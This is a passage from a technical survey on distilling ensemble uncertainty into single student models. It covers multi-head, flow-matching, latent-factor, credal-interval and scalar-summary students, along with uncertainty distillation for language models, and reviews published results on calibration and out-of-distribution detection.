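The table gives AUROC using mutual information for a spiking transformer, one of the two architectures tested. UCM and AID contain aerial photographs, and the other two sets contain satellite images of land cover.

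| Out-of-distribution images | Five networks | Three bodies, cross-entropy only | Three bodies, with disagreement term | One body, with disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| AID | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| Land cover, overlapping classes | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.925 | 0.883 |
| Land cover, new classes | 0.937 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.904 |

The disagreement term improved detection on every set, and three bodies with five heads each did better than five separate networks. Five heads add about 4% to the size of a body, so the three-body model has about as many parameters as 3.1 networks. For the second architecture, a ResNet-19, three bodies with the disagreement term were at best slightly better than five networks.

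The results were less favourable at a fixed alarm threshold, which Anumasa and colleagues set so that each model accepted 95% of familiar images. On land-cover images with overlapping classes, the ResNet-19 model with three bodies accepted 39.5% of the unfamiliar images, while five networks accepted 31.2%, even though the three-body model had a slightly higher AUROC.

The objective also makes the heads disagree about every blurred image, including a forest that is still easy to recognize. Distillation could instead include blurred images in the transfer set and let the teacher's members determine how much the heads should disagree about each one. The training data would then contain roughly ten times as much disagreement as clean images do.

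### What one body leaves out

With the disagreement term in place, going from one body to three raised AUROC on all four sets for both architectures. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let θ stand for the parameters of the body and φ for the parameters that differ between members with the same body. For an ensemble in which both vary, the chain rule of mutual information gives

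$$I(Y;\theta,\phi\mid x)=I(Y;\theta\mid x)+I(Y;\phi\mid x,\theta)$$

The left side is the ensemble's full mutual information for the label Y. The first term on the right comes from differences between bodies, and the second is the average disagreement among members that share a body. A model with a single body can represent only the second kind of disagreement, and only for its own body.

Suppose half of the possible bodies map an unusual image to cat features, the other half map it to dog features, and all the heads on any one body agree. The first term is then large and the second is zero, and a model with only one of these bodies would be confident.

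The equation is exact, but it doesn't give the size of each term for a given input. Because separately trained networks agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones, Şuteu and Şerban infer that the missing term dominates on out-of-distribution inputs. They expect a shared body to remain well calibrated on corrupted versions of familiar images, which it can still represent.

They tested this on models whose four members share a body and differ only in their output layers and the scaling factors of their normalisation layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. The members learned from labels, without distillation. The next table shows results for a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its third row shows LoRA-Ensemble, an existing method that freezes the pretrained body and gives each member small trainable adapters inside it.

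| | Calibration error (%) | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.1 | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Four separately fine-tuned networks | 1.3 | 0.802 | 0.902 |
| Frozen body with adapters | 6.1 | 0.809 | 0.918 |
| Shared body with scaling factors | 1.1 | 0.780 | 0.892 |

The shared body was the best calibrated on average and stayed well calibrated as corruption increased, but it was worse than even a single network at detection on similar images. The members with adapters, which can change the features, were the best at detection, though their calibration error varied greatly between runs. These results fit the argument, but the test is imperfect because the four separate networks also started from the same pretrained model.

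Results for networks trained from scratch are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network with a shared body had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.960 for four separate networks. On CIFAR-100, the shared-body network did better, with 0.826 compared with 0.679, but the four separate networks had a high calibration error of 22.9% and may be a poor benchmark. Şuteu and Şerban suggest that the members can shape the body's features when they train together with it.

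*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) gives its heads different adapter sizes, dropout rates and ways of pooling the features of a frozen text encoder. On restaurant reviews, the variance among five heads correlated at 0.25 with the model's errors, compared with 0.20 for five separate networks. Both correlations are weak, and the model with heads was less accurate (68.2% against 71.1%).

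The chain-rule argument applies less strictly to a distilled student because its body doesn't have to be any one member's body. It could learn the features that lead some members to predict a cat and those that lead others to predict a dog, and pass both sets to the heads. This would require a body large enough for several members' features and a transfer set on which those features lead to different predictions. Tran and colleagues used a body with the same layers as a single ensemble member and didn't try a wider one, so their 7% doesn't show how much disagreement a larger body could keep.

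## Students that generate predictions or output probability intervals

A generative student takes an input and random noise and returns a prediction that could have come from an ensemble member, so new noise gives a new prediction. Unlike a Dirichlet or Gaussian student, it doesn't assume a shape for the spread of the members' predictions, and unlike a multi-head student, it doesn't need a separate head for each member. Other students output only a summary of the members' predictions, such as the lowest and highest probability that any member gave to each class, or a single number such as the members' average entropy.

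### Turning noise into a member's logits

Flow matching is a technique from image generation that gradually moves random noise towards a realistic sample. Park, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*, used it to generate logits. (They are a different group from Park, Lee and colleagues, whose student comes next.) A training step for an input x goes as follows:

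1. Draw a noise vector z₀ with one entry per class from a Gaussian with standard deviation 4.
2. Pick an ensemble member at random and take its logits for x, called z₁.
3. Pick a time t between 0 and 1, and find the point that far along the straight line from noise to logits, z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁.
4. Give the student t, z_t and features of x, and train its output u to match the direction of the line:

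$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(t)\,\|u(t,z_t,x)-(z_1-z_0)\|^2\big]$$

The weight λ(t) keeps the loss on a similar scale for all t. The student's input doesn't identify which member the line leads to, so its best output is the average direction over all lines that could pass through z_t. To generate a prediction, one starts from new noise at t = 0 and follows u in steps until t = 1.

The two members that were nearly certain of opposite classes had logit differences of 4.6 and −4.6. With exact training and very small steps, noise samples that start with a positive difference end at 4.6, and those that start with a negative difference end at −4.6. Half of the generated predictions then match each member, so the predictions have the same mutual information as the ensemble.

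Taking too few steps removes the disagreement among the generated predictions. At t = 0, z_t is pure noise and contains no information about which member it will lead to, so the best direction points from the noise to the members' average logits. A single full step would take every noise vector to that average, making all the predictions identical. Park, Nam and colleagues used Heun's method, which runs the student twice per step and averages the two directions. Their main image results used seven runs of the student per prediction, and they report that five were enough for good logits. A diffusion model, a related kind of generator, needed 35 runs to reach a slightly worse negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 (0.224 against 0.216).

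These repeated runs take little compute because only a small network repeats. A large frozen network turns the image into features once, and the small network, which has about 330,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, does the rest. On CIFAR-100, the large network took 1.4 milliseconds for one image, and the small one took 0.1 milliseconds to process 256 noise vectors at once, so seven runs add about 0.7 milliseconds for 256 predictions. Functional ensemble distillation, a generative student from 2022, runs its full network for each prediction, which takes 24.7 milliseconds for a batch of 256. As with heads on a shared body, though, the frozen features limit how much the predictions can differ.

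The teacher in the image experiments was an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, each with a Gaussian around its parameters for sampling more members. The frozen network was a mean-distilled student. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error in percent.

| | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, calibration error | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, calibration error | CIFAR-100, negative log-likelihood |
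|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.2 | 4.6 | 73.5 | 17.3 | 1.369 |
| Mean-distilled | 93.1 | 2.0 | 76.0 | 7.3 | 0.965 |
| Proxy-trained Dirichlet | 93.7 | 2.3 | 76.1 | 8.4 | 1.031 |
| Functional ensemble distillation | 92.2 | 0.9 | 72.1 | 2.8 | 1.026 |
| Flow matching | 93.1 | 0.9 | 76.1 | 5.6 | 0.932 |
| Teacher | 94.6 | 0.7 | 77.7 | 1.8 | 0.835 |

Flow matching left the mean-distilled network's accuracy almost unchanged and improved its calibration. On CIFAR-100, it closed about a quarter of the gap in negative log-likelihood between the mean-distilled student and the teacher. The Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one set of predictions has to move to match another, gives more direct evidence about disagreement. On CIFAR-10 test images, the flow-matching student's predictions were closer to the teacher's by this measure than those of the Dirichlet student or functional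 ensemble distillation. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.934, compared with 0.935 for the teacher and 0.912 for the mean-distilled student, but this test used the entropy of the predictions, so it doesn't isolate disagreement.

Park, Nam and colleagues also attached a small network of this kind to the 2023 language model LLaMA-2-7B. On a set of difficult science questions, the calibration error was 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for mean distillation and 9.1% for the teacher.

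### How much disagreement the transfer set contains

Park, Nam and colleagues compared how much the ensemble members disagree on several transfer sets of images, measuring disagreement as the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes.

| Images | Variance of the members' predictions |
|---|---|
| Training images | 0.0018 |
| Training images, blended in pairs | 0.0355 |
| Training images, blended and randomly distorted | 0.0948 |
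| Held-out images from the same dataset | 0.0436 |
| Auxiliary images from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.1436 |

The teacher's members disagreed 24 times as much on held-out images as on training images. With the plain training images as the transfer set, all three distribution-distilled students had less disagreement than the teacher on test images. The flow-matching student's negative log-likelihood improved with each more varied transfer set, up to the auxiliary images. The Dirichlet student did best with blended images, and functional ensemble distillation did best with blended and distorted ones. Both got worse with more varied sets. Their predictions kept spreading out, but more spread helps only on inputs where the teacher's members disagree.

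### Members as draws from a random function

A flow-matching student learns the spread at each input separately. But each ensemble member is a single function, so its errors on different inputs can be correlated. Suppose one member predicts 10 for a first input and 20 for a second, while another predicts 14 and 12. Their totals are 30 and 26, so the epistemic variance of the total is 4. Adding the variances at the two inputs, as if the errors were independent, would give 4 + 16 = 20.

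Park, Lee and colleagues keep this link by treating each member as a draw from a random function:

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)^{\top}z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_q)$$

The student network outputs the average function μ(x) and q further numbers Φ(x), called factor loadings. Each member has one vector z of q numbers, which stays the same for every input. The example needs only one factor. With μ equal to 12 and 16 and Φ equal to 2 and −4, z = −1 gives the first member and z = 1 gives the second. Once the student has run and produced μ and Φ, drawing another member takes only new random numbers and a little multiplication.

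Fitting the model is harder, because nobody knows the members' z vectors. Park, Lee and colleagues use expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the unknown vectors and updating the network. Their version allows for Gaussian noise with variance σ² in the members' outputs. The first half of each round calculates the likely z for member i from its outputs f_i on the transfer set:

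$$V=\Big(I+\frac{\Phi^{\top}\Phi}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[z_i]=\frac{V\,\Phi^{\top}(f_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2}$$

For the first member above, with σ² = 1, this gives V = 1/21 and an estimate of −20/21 (about −0.95). The second half adjusts the network by gradient steps to make the members' outputs more likely, given these estimates and their remaining uncertainty V. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Park, Lee and colleagues first train the network and the z vectors together, with a penalty that keeps the vectors looking like draws from a standard Gaussian. In their tests on house prices, this gave better and much less variable results than a random start, except when q was very small.

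The network has the same structure as a multi-head student, with z as the weights of a head. Hydra learns one fixed set of head weights for each member, while the latent factor student learns a distribution over head weights, so its size depends on q rather than on the number of members. For the house prices, the teacher's 50 networks had 90,000 parameters in total, a Hydra student had 6,650 and the latent factor student had 1,862. The teacher's 95% intervals contained about 96% of the true prices, compared with 92% for the latent factor student's intervals and 90% for Hydra's.

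For classification, the student models all the logits together:

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+L\,Z\,\Phi(x)$$

Z is now a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with one row per class, and L is a learned matrix that is the same for every input. The covariance of the logits at x is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x)\big)=\|\Phi(x)\|^2\,LL^{\top}$$

The input changes only the overall size of the spread. If the members disagree about "dog" and "fox" on one image and about "ship" and "truck" on another, the student has to use the same pattern of spread for both. Its prediction for each input is also a Gaussian over logits, so it understates the disagreement between two members with opposite predictions, as the Gaussian students of 2020 do. For K classes, L has about K²/2 entries, or 800 million for a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens.

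### A comparison of four kinds of student

Park, Lee and colleagues compared their student with a proxy-trained Dirichlet, flow matching and Hydra. The teacher had four members, and the students used smaller networks than those members. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 23.5 million parameters in total and the latent factor student had 0.38 million. The first four numeric columns are percentages, and the last three give AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score.

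| | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, calibration error | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, calibration error | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, four networks | 94.2 | 0.9 | 81.4 | 1.4 | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Four separate small networks | 92.9 | 3.9 | 79.3 | 12.9 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Hydra | 93.2 | 4.2 | 77.4 | 12.7 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
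| Proxy-trained Dirichlet | 90.9 | 2.1 | 67.6 | 7.4 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Flow matching | 90.6 | 2.8 | 64.2 | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| Latent factor | 93.4 | 2.8 | 79.7 | 9.5 | 0.936 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

The latent factor student was the most accurate student on both datasets, and its disagreement detected house numbers almost as well as the teacher's. The Dirichlet student did slightly better on the other two sets, despite its lower accuracy. Hydra's mutual information was by far the worst score, as expected if its heads hardly disagree. These results don't show whether the latent factor student's mutual information is the right size.

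The low scores for flow matching are hard to interpret. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 64.2% here but 76.1% in the experiments of Park, Nam and colleagues, who used a different architecture, a different teacher and a frozen network that had already learned the teacher's average prediction. Each group also got the best overall results from its own method, so it is still unclear which of these two students is better.

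The two groups also reached different conclusions about blended inputs. Blending two photographs made the teacher's members disagree usefully, but blending the data for two houses produced a worse student than using the original data. Park, Lee and colleagues trained the teacher on half of the house-price training data and tried several transfer sets. Distilling on the other half gave a negative log-likelihood of 2.48, compared with 2.63 for the teacher's own training data and 2.80 for blends of that data. However, holding back data leaves the teacher with less to learn from.

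### A lower and an upper probability for each class

*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ensemble members' predictions with an interval for each class, from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives to that class.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
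| Member 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lower probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Width | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The intervals allow every probability vector whose entries lie inside them and sum to 1. Such a set of probability vectors is a credal set. To choose a class, one also needs a single vector, and Wang and colleagues get one by moving the same fraction β of the way up every interval:

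$$p^*_c=\underline{p}_c+\beta\,(\overline{p}_c-\underline{p}_c),\qquad \beta=\frac{1-\sum_c\underline{p}_c}{\sum_c(\overline{p}_c-\underline{p}_c)}$$

The lower probabilities sum to 0.5 and the interval widths sum to 1, so β = 0.5 and the prediction is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The ordinary average of the members' predictions is (0.47, 0.37, 0.17).

The epistemic score is the highest entropy in the credal set, which serves as the total uncertainty, minus the lowest, which serves as the aleatoric part. The most even vector that the intervals allow is (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), with an entropy of 1.096 nats, and the most concentrated is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with 0.802 nats. The epistemic score is therefore 0.294 nats, about three times the ensemble's mutual information of 0.097 nats.

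For K classes, the student outputs 2K + 1 numbers: the vector p*, the K widths and β. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's p* and the student's, plus the squared errors in the widths and in β. At run time, the lower probability is p* minus β times the width, and the upper probability is the lower one plus the width. Both are then clipped between 0 and 1. The student took 2.26 seconds to predict the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while the five-network teacher took about 11.1. Finding the two entropies requires a small optimisation for each input, which Wang and colleagues say adds only marginal computation for up to ten classes.

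The intervals depend only on the most extreme predictions, so a single unusual member can change them greatly. If nine members predict (0.99, 0.01) and one predicts (0.01, 0.99), both intervals run from 0.01 to 0.99. The epistemic score is 0.637 nats, the same as for an even split, while mutual information falls to 0.286 nats. The prediction p* becomes (0.5, 0.5), although nine of the ten members are nearly certain of the first class. Adding members can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so an alarm threshold chosen for an ensemble of five may not suit one of 20.

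### Detection with intervals

Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the students distilled from them on images of house numbers and on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The table lists AUROC with total uncertainty, then with epistemic uncertainty. Single networks and mean-distilled students have only the AUROC with total uncertainty.

| Architecture, unfamiliar images | Single network | Mean-distilled | Dirichlet | Intervals | Ensemble |
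|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, house numbers | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.910 / 0.909 | 0.925 / 0.936 | 0.915 / 0.900 |
| VGG-16, corrupted | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.955 / 0.938 | 0.956 / 0.965 | 0.965 / 0.932 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.875 / 0.878 | 0.888 / 0.887 | 0.888 / 0.876 |
| ResNet-18, corrupted | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.957 / 0.956 | 0.966 / 0.974 | 0.963 / 0.924 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, house numbers | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.888 / 0.868 | 0.948 / 0.967 | 0.949 / 0.895 |
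| Pretrained ResNet-50, corrupted | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.910 / 0.895 | 0.952 / 0.968 | 0.941 / 0.878 |

The interval student's epistemic score was the best or joint best in five of the six rows and beat the ensemble's mutual information in all six. But the student and the ensemble use different scores. Wang and colleagues did not calculate the interval score from the ensemble's predictions in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the score and how much from distillation. Some of it probably comes from the score, since they cite earlier work in which intervals improved the uncertainty estimates of ensembles without distillation. The Dirichlet results for ResNet-50 are a weak baseline because that student classified only 80% of the ordinary test images correctly.

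Training at a raised temperature may also matter. Wang and colleagues soften the members' predictions with T = 2.5 before computing the intervals. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the interval is 0.01 wide, but softening widens it to about 0.037. This gives the student more disagreement to learn from on training images. But the temperature applies to the student's p* and not to its widths, so if p* returns to T = 1 after training, the student's intervals no longer match the teacher's in size.

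The student's average calibration was poor. With VGG-16, its calibration error was 6.7%, compared with 1.5% for the ensemble and 6.4% for a single network. This measure uses only p*, not the intervals. Wang and colleagues also expect trouble with 100 or more classes, where most probabilities are close to zero and the squared errors could make training unstable. A similar problem can arise with few classes, because β is a ratio of two quantities that both approach zero when the ensemble members agree.

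In a medical test closer to practical use, the models classified images of lymph node tissue as tumour or not, and Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as they discarded more and more of the most uncertain images. For images from unfamiliar scanners, the average accuracy over all discard rates was 97.1% for the student using interval width, 95.9% for the ensemble using epistemic uncertainty, and 96.6% for the ensemble using total uncertainty.

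### Distilling one chosen number

The simplest alternative is to decide in advance which summary matters and train a student to output it. Vadera and colleagues did this in 2020 for averages over a Bayesian posterior. One chooses a quantity g that a single sampled network can supply for an input, such as the entropy of its prediction, and trains the student's output s(x) to match its average. Squared error shows why this works:

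$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(s(x)-g_m(x)\big)^2=\big(s(x)-\bar g(x)\big)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(g_m(x)-\bar g(x)\big)^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so the best output is the average ḡ(x). Training can therefore use one sampled network at a time. At run time, the summary requires one extra output or one extra small network.

Mutual information doesn't fit this scheme because it depends on the average prediction of all the networks, so no single network can supply it. The student's estimate is therefore the difference between two learned entropies, which makes small values unreliable. If the true entropies are 0.30 and 0.28 nats, the mutual information is 0.02 nats, and an error of 0.03 in the second entropy changes the estimate to either 0.05 or −0.01. True mutual information can't be negative, but nothing in the training prevents a negative estimate.

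Even a perfect value hides what the members disagree about. In the next table, both ensembles have two members.

| | Member 1 (cat, dog, fox) | Member 2 (cat, dog, fox) | Average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Ensemble B | (0.89, 0.055, 0.055) | (0.11, 0.445, 0.445) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.347 |

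The members of ensemble A agree that the chance of a cat is 0.5 and disagree only about the alternative. The members of ensemble B disagree strongly about whether it is a cat. A student that learns the average prediction and the average entropy gives the same output for both ensembles. Intervals would distinguish them, since the interval for "cat" has width 0 in ensemble A and 0.78 in ensemble B. Distilling the average squared probability of "cat" would also distinguish them, because it gives the variance for that class, but someone would have to choose that quantity before training.

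## Distilling uncertainty in language models

Training five or ten large language models just to see where they disagree is too expensive, so the teacher is usually one pretrained model run many times, with something changed between runs. How to interpret disagreement between the runs depends on what was changed.

### What takes the place of the ensemble

A prompt ensemble puts the same question to one model in several equivalent phrasings. Bayesian Prompt Ensembles, a method from 2024, leaves the model unchanged and learns a weight for each phrasing from a small labelled dataset. Disagreement among the answers shows how much they depend on the phrasing, so it can't detect a false answer that the model gives to every phrasing.

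Bayesian methods change a few of the weights. They often build on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 between them. Laplace-LoRA trains this addition once, then fits a Gaussian around it and can draw as many variants as needed. BLoB instead learns the Gaussian during training. The variants disagree where the fine-tuning data leave these few weights undetermined. But they share all the pretrained weights and lie close to a single solution. In image classifiers, such variants disagreed much less than separately trained networks.

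One can also add random noise to the weights without fitting the noise to data. The size of the disagreement then depends on how much noise the experimenter adds.

Repeated sampling runs the same model on the same prompt several times. A language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its reasoning can lead to different answers on different runs. Each run ends in one answer, which has an entropy of zero, so mutual information attributes all the entropy of the answers to disagreement between runs. It therefore can't distinguish a question with two good answers from one on which the model is guessing between two.

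### Evidential distillation

In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk compared a mean-distilled student, which they call the softmax student, with a Dirichlet student. Teachers and students all used Mistral 7B Instruct. One teacher was a prompt ensemble and the other was Laplace-LoRA with 10,000 sampled variants. The Dirichlet student minimised the same likelihood loss as the image students of 2019, except that the prompts had learned weights instead of equal ones. Neither loss used the true labels, but those labels determined when training stopped.

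The Dirichlet student computes its concentrations differently from the image students:

$$\alpha_c = 1+\ln\big(1+\exp(z_c)\big)$$

The formula keeps every concentration above 1, which limits the student's mutual information to about 0.19 nats with two labels and 0.37 with ten, as the added 1 does in the proxy loss. It also prevents the student from representing much disagreement when its prediction is confident. To give one of two labels a probability of 0.99, the student needs a total concentration of at least 100, which leaves almost no spread.

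The tasks were to judge whether Amazon product reviews and sentences from film reviews (SST2) are positive, whether YouTube comments are spam, and which of ten topics a Yahoo question belongs to. The table gives expected calibration error in percent.

| | Prompt teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student | Laplace teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
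| SST2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| YouTube | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Yahoo | 19.4 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With the prompt teacher, the Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the softmax student on three of the four tasks. With the Laplace teacher, the softmax student was calibrated as well or better on three, and it had the lower negative log-likelihood on SST2 and Yahoo. The two students' accuracies were always within about one percentage point of each other. Both were much faster than the prompt teacher because they run only once per input, and the Dirichlet student was between 11 and 36 times as fast.

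Some students were better calibrated than their teachers, but this doesn't show that they copied their teachers faithfully. Nemani and colleagues attribute the better calibration to early stopping and the regularising effect of the Dirichlet.

The poor result on YouTube probably comes from the student's concentrations, which totaled between 2 and 12 for every test comment. The less likely label always has a concentration of at least 1, so the student could never be more than about 92% sure, even of obvious spam. Nemani and colleagues also tried giving every input the same total, and on this task a total of about 100 gave the lowest calibration error.

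In another test, with the Laplace teacher, fixing the total at five times the number of labels lowered the calibration error on SST2 from 1.9% to 0.3%, although the test was run only once. With a fixed total, the student's mutual information depends only on its average prediction, so the better-calibrated student could no longer represent disagreement separately.

### Better detection with a different kind of uncertainty

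For out-of-distribution detection, Nemani and colleagues trained the models on Amazon reviews, with the prompt ensemble as teacher, and tested them on the other three datasets. The AUROC columns are based on total uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty, in that order. The last two columns give the teacher's and the Dirichlet student's average uncertainty on the unfamiliar text, in nats.

| Unfamiliar text | AUROC, teacher | AUROC, Dirichlet | AUROC, softmax | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
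|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| YouTube | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.57 |
| Yahoo | 0.90 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 2.07 |

The Dirichlet student was the best detector of unfamiliar text on every dataset, but mostly because of its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to measure noise in the data. On YouTube comments, epistemic uncertainty made up about a third of the teacher's total uncertainty but only 5% of the student's. Uncertainty that came from unfamiliar text therefore appeared in the student's estimates as noise, and someone using its epistemic score to choose which examples to label next would underestimate how much there was to learn.

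On SST2, the teacher's disagreement was no better than chance at detecting the film reviews, so the student's 0.82 must come from something else. The number of labels alone could account for most of the separation behind the perfect score on Yahoo. Yahoo has ten labels and Amazon has two, and the entropy of a two-label prediction can't exceed 0.69 nats, while the student averaged 2.16 nats on Yahoo.

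### Dist2ill and the averaged prediction

Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist2ill*, call their method distributional distillation, but the distribution is over answers. In the classification version, a BLoB teacher makes 100 predictions for each training question, and the student learns to match their average. Early in training, the loss gives more weight to the true labels, because matching the averages from the start was unstable.

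This is mean distillation, so the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is gone before training begins.

The student preserved the teacher's average prediction well. It was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its calibration error was 2.6%, compared with 2.9% for the teacher using ten samples, 8.2% for an ensemble of separately fine-tuned models, and 9.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues claim the best calibration error on all six of their familiar datasets, but their results show it on only three.

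They then tested the OpenBookQA student on college-level questions. Its calibration error rose to 13.7% in chemistry and 15.7% in physics, compared with 16.7% and 12.8% for the teacher. The student's accuracy was about 40% in both subjects.

### Several answers in one response

The evidence that a language-model student can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty comes only from tasks whose answers are drawn from a fixed list of two to ten labels. But the solution to a maths problem can be any number or expression, so the student has no fixed set of outputs to spread its probability over.

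Zhao and colleagues handle this by having the student write down its own list of candidates. The teacher is the student's own starting model, which solves each training problem several times. A program groups equivalent answers and counts them. If 12 of 20 attempts end in 42, four in 40, two in 36 and two in other numbers, the target probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the last for "others". The student learns to write one worked solution for each candidate, with a marker after each. A small extra network reads the model's internal state at the markers and outputs the probabilities. Training minimises

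$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{prob}}$$

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting the text and the second is the cross-entropy between the target probabilities and the student's. The weight λ starts low so that the student can first learn the format.

The argument for these targets is that a model's answer frequencies are well calibrated if it makes enough attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 maths problems. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy soon levelled off but calibration kept improving, and the calibration error fell below 10% for most models. However, they describe only three attempts per problem in their training setup. If the student learned only from these, every target probability was a multiple of one third.

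The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the MATH-500 problems and the harder AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025. "Solved" is the percentage of problems for which at least one of up to three candidates was right. The single solution is one candidate treated as fully confident, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

| | MATH-500, calibration error (%) | MATH-500, solved | MATH-500, tokens | AIME, calibration error (%) | AIME, solved |
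|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 16.4 | 83.6 | 754 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Prompt asking for three answers with probabilities | 39.9 | 57.2 | 452 | 87.5 | 8.3 |
| Dist2ill | 9.0 | 79.8 | 1,013 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| Three separate attempts | 9.6 | 84.4 | 2,057 | 43.5 | 23.3 |
| 100 separate attempts | 3.2 | 89.6 | – | 19.5 | 46.7 |

Dist2ill was about as well calibrated as three separate attempts and used half the tokens on MATH-500. But its three candidates solved fewer of those problems than a single ordinary solution did, and it was much worse calibrated than 100 attempts. Its calibration error on AIME was 40%, which is too high for anyone to rely on the stated probabilities.

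Because the targets come from repeated sampling, these probabilities reflect total uncertainty. If the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, the student learns to be confident in it.

### Disagreement among small draft models

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the large model in use and estimates its uncertainty with several small models. The idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens and the large target model check them all at once.

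The quantity they want is the target's epistemic uncertainty at each token. Suppose one had many plausible versions of the target, with predictions p_θ and average p_T. Their mutual information is the average of KL(p_θ ‖ p_T). Running all those versions is too expensive, so Park, Yeom and colleagues replace them with K drafts, whose predictions are q_k and whose average is q_mix:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,q_{\text{mix}})}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,p_T)}_{\text{distance from the target}}$$

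Another distilled model provides p_T. It learns from a few randomly perturbed copies of the target at a time, so it approaches the average of all the copies.

The equation is exact, but the substitution before it is an assumption: that the drafts differ from the target's average in the way that plausible versions of the target would. A small model can differ from a large one simply because it is less capable. Suppose every version of the target gives the next token a probability of 0.99, while all the drafts are undecided between that token and another. The target's true epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the estimate is

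$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61\ \text{nats}$$

All of it comes from the second term, the drafts' own shortcomings. Training the drafts to imitate the target makes this term smaller.

Park, Yeom and colleagues ran their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and six Llama 3.2 3B models as drafts. They trained the drafts on different portions of the target's generated answers to make them differ. They treated the disagreement among three copies of the target with random noise in their weights as the "true" epistemic uncertainty, so the test measures how well the drafts predict the effect of that noise.

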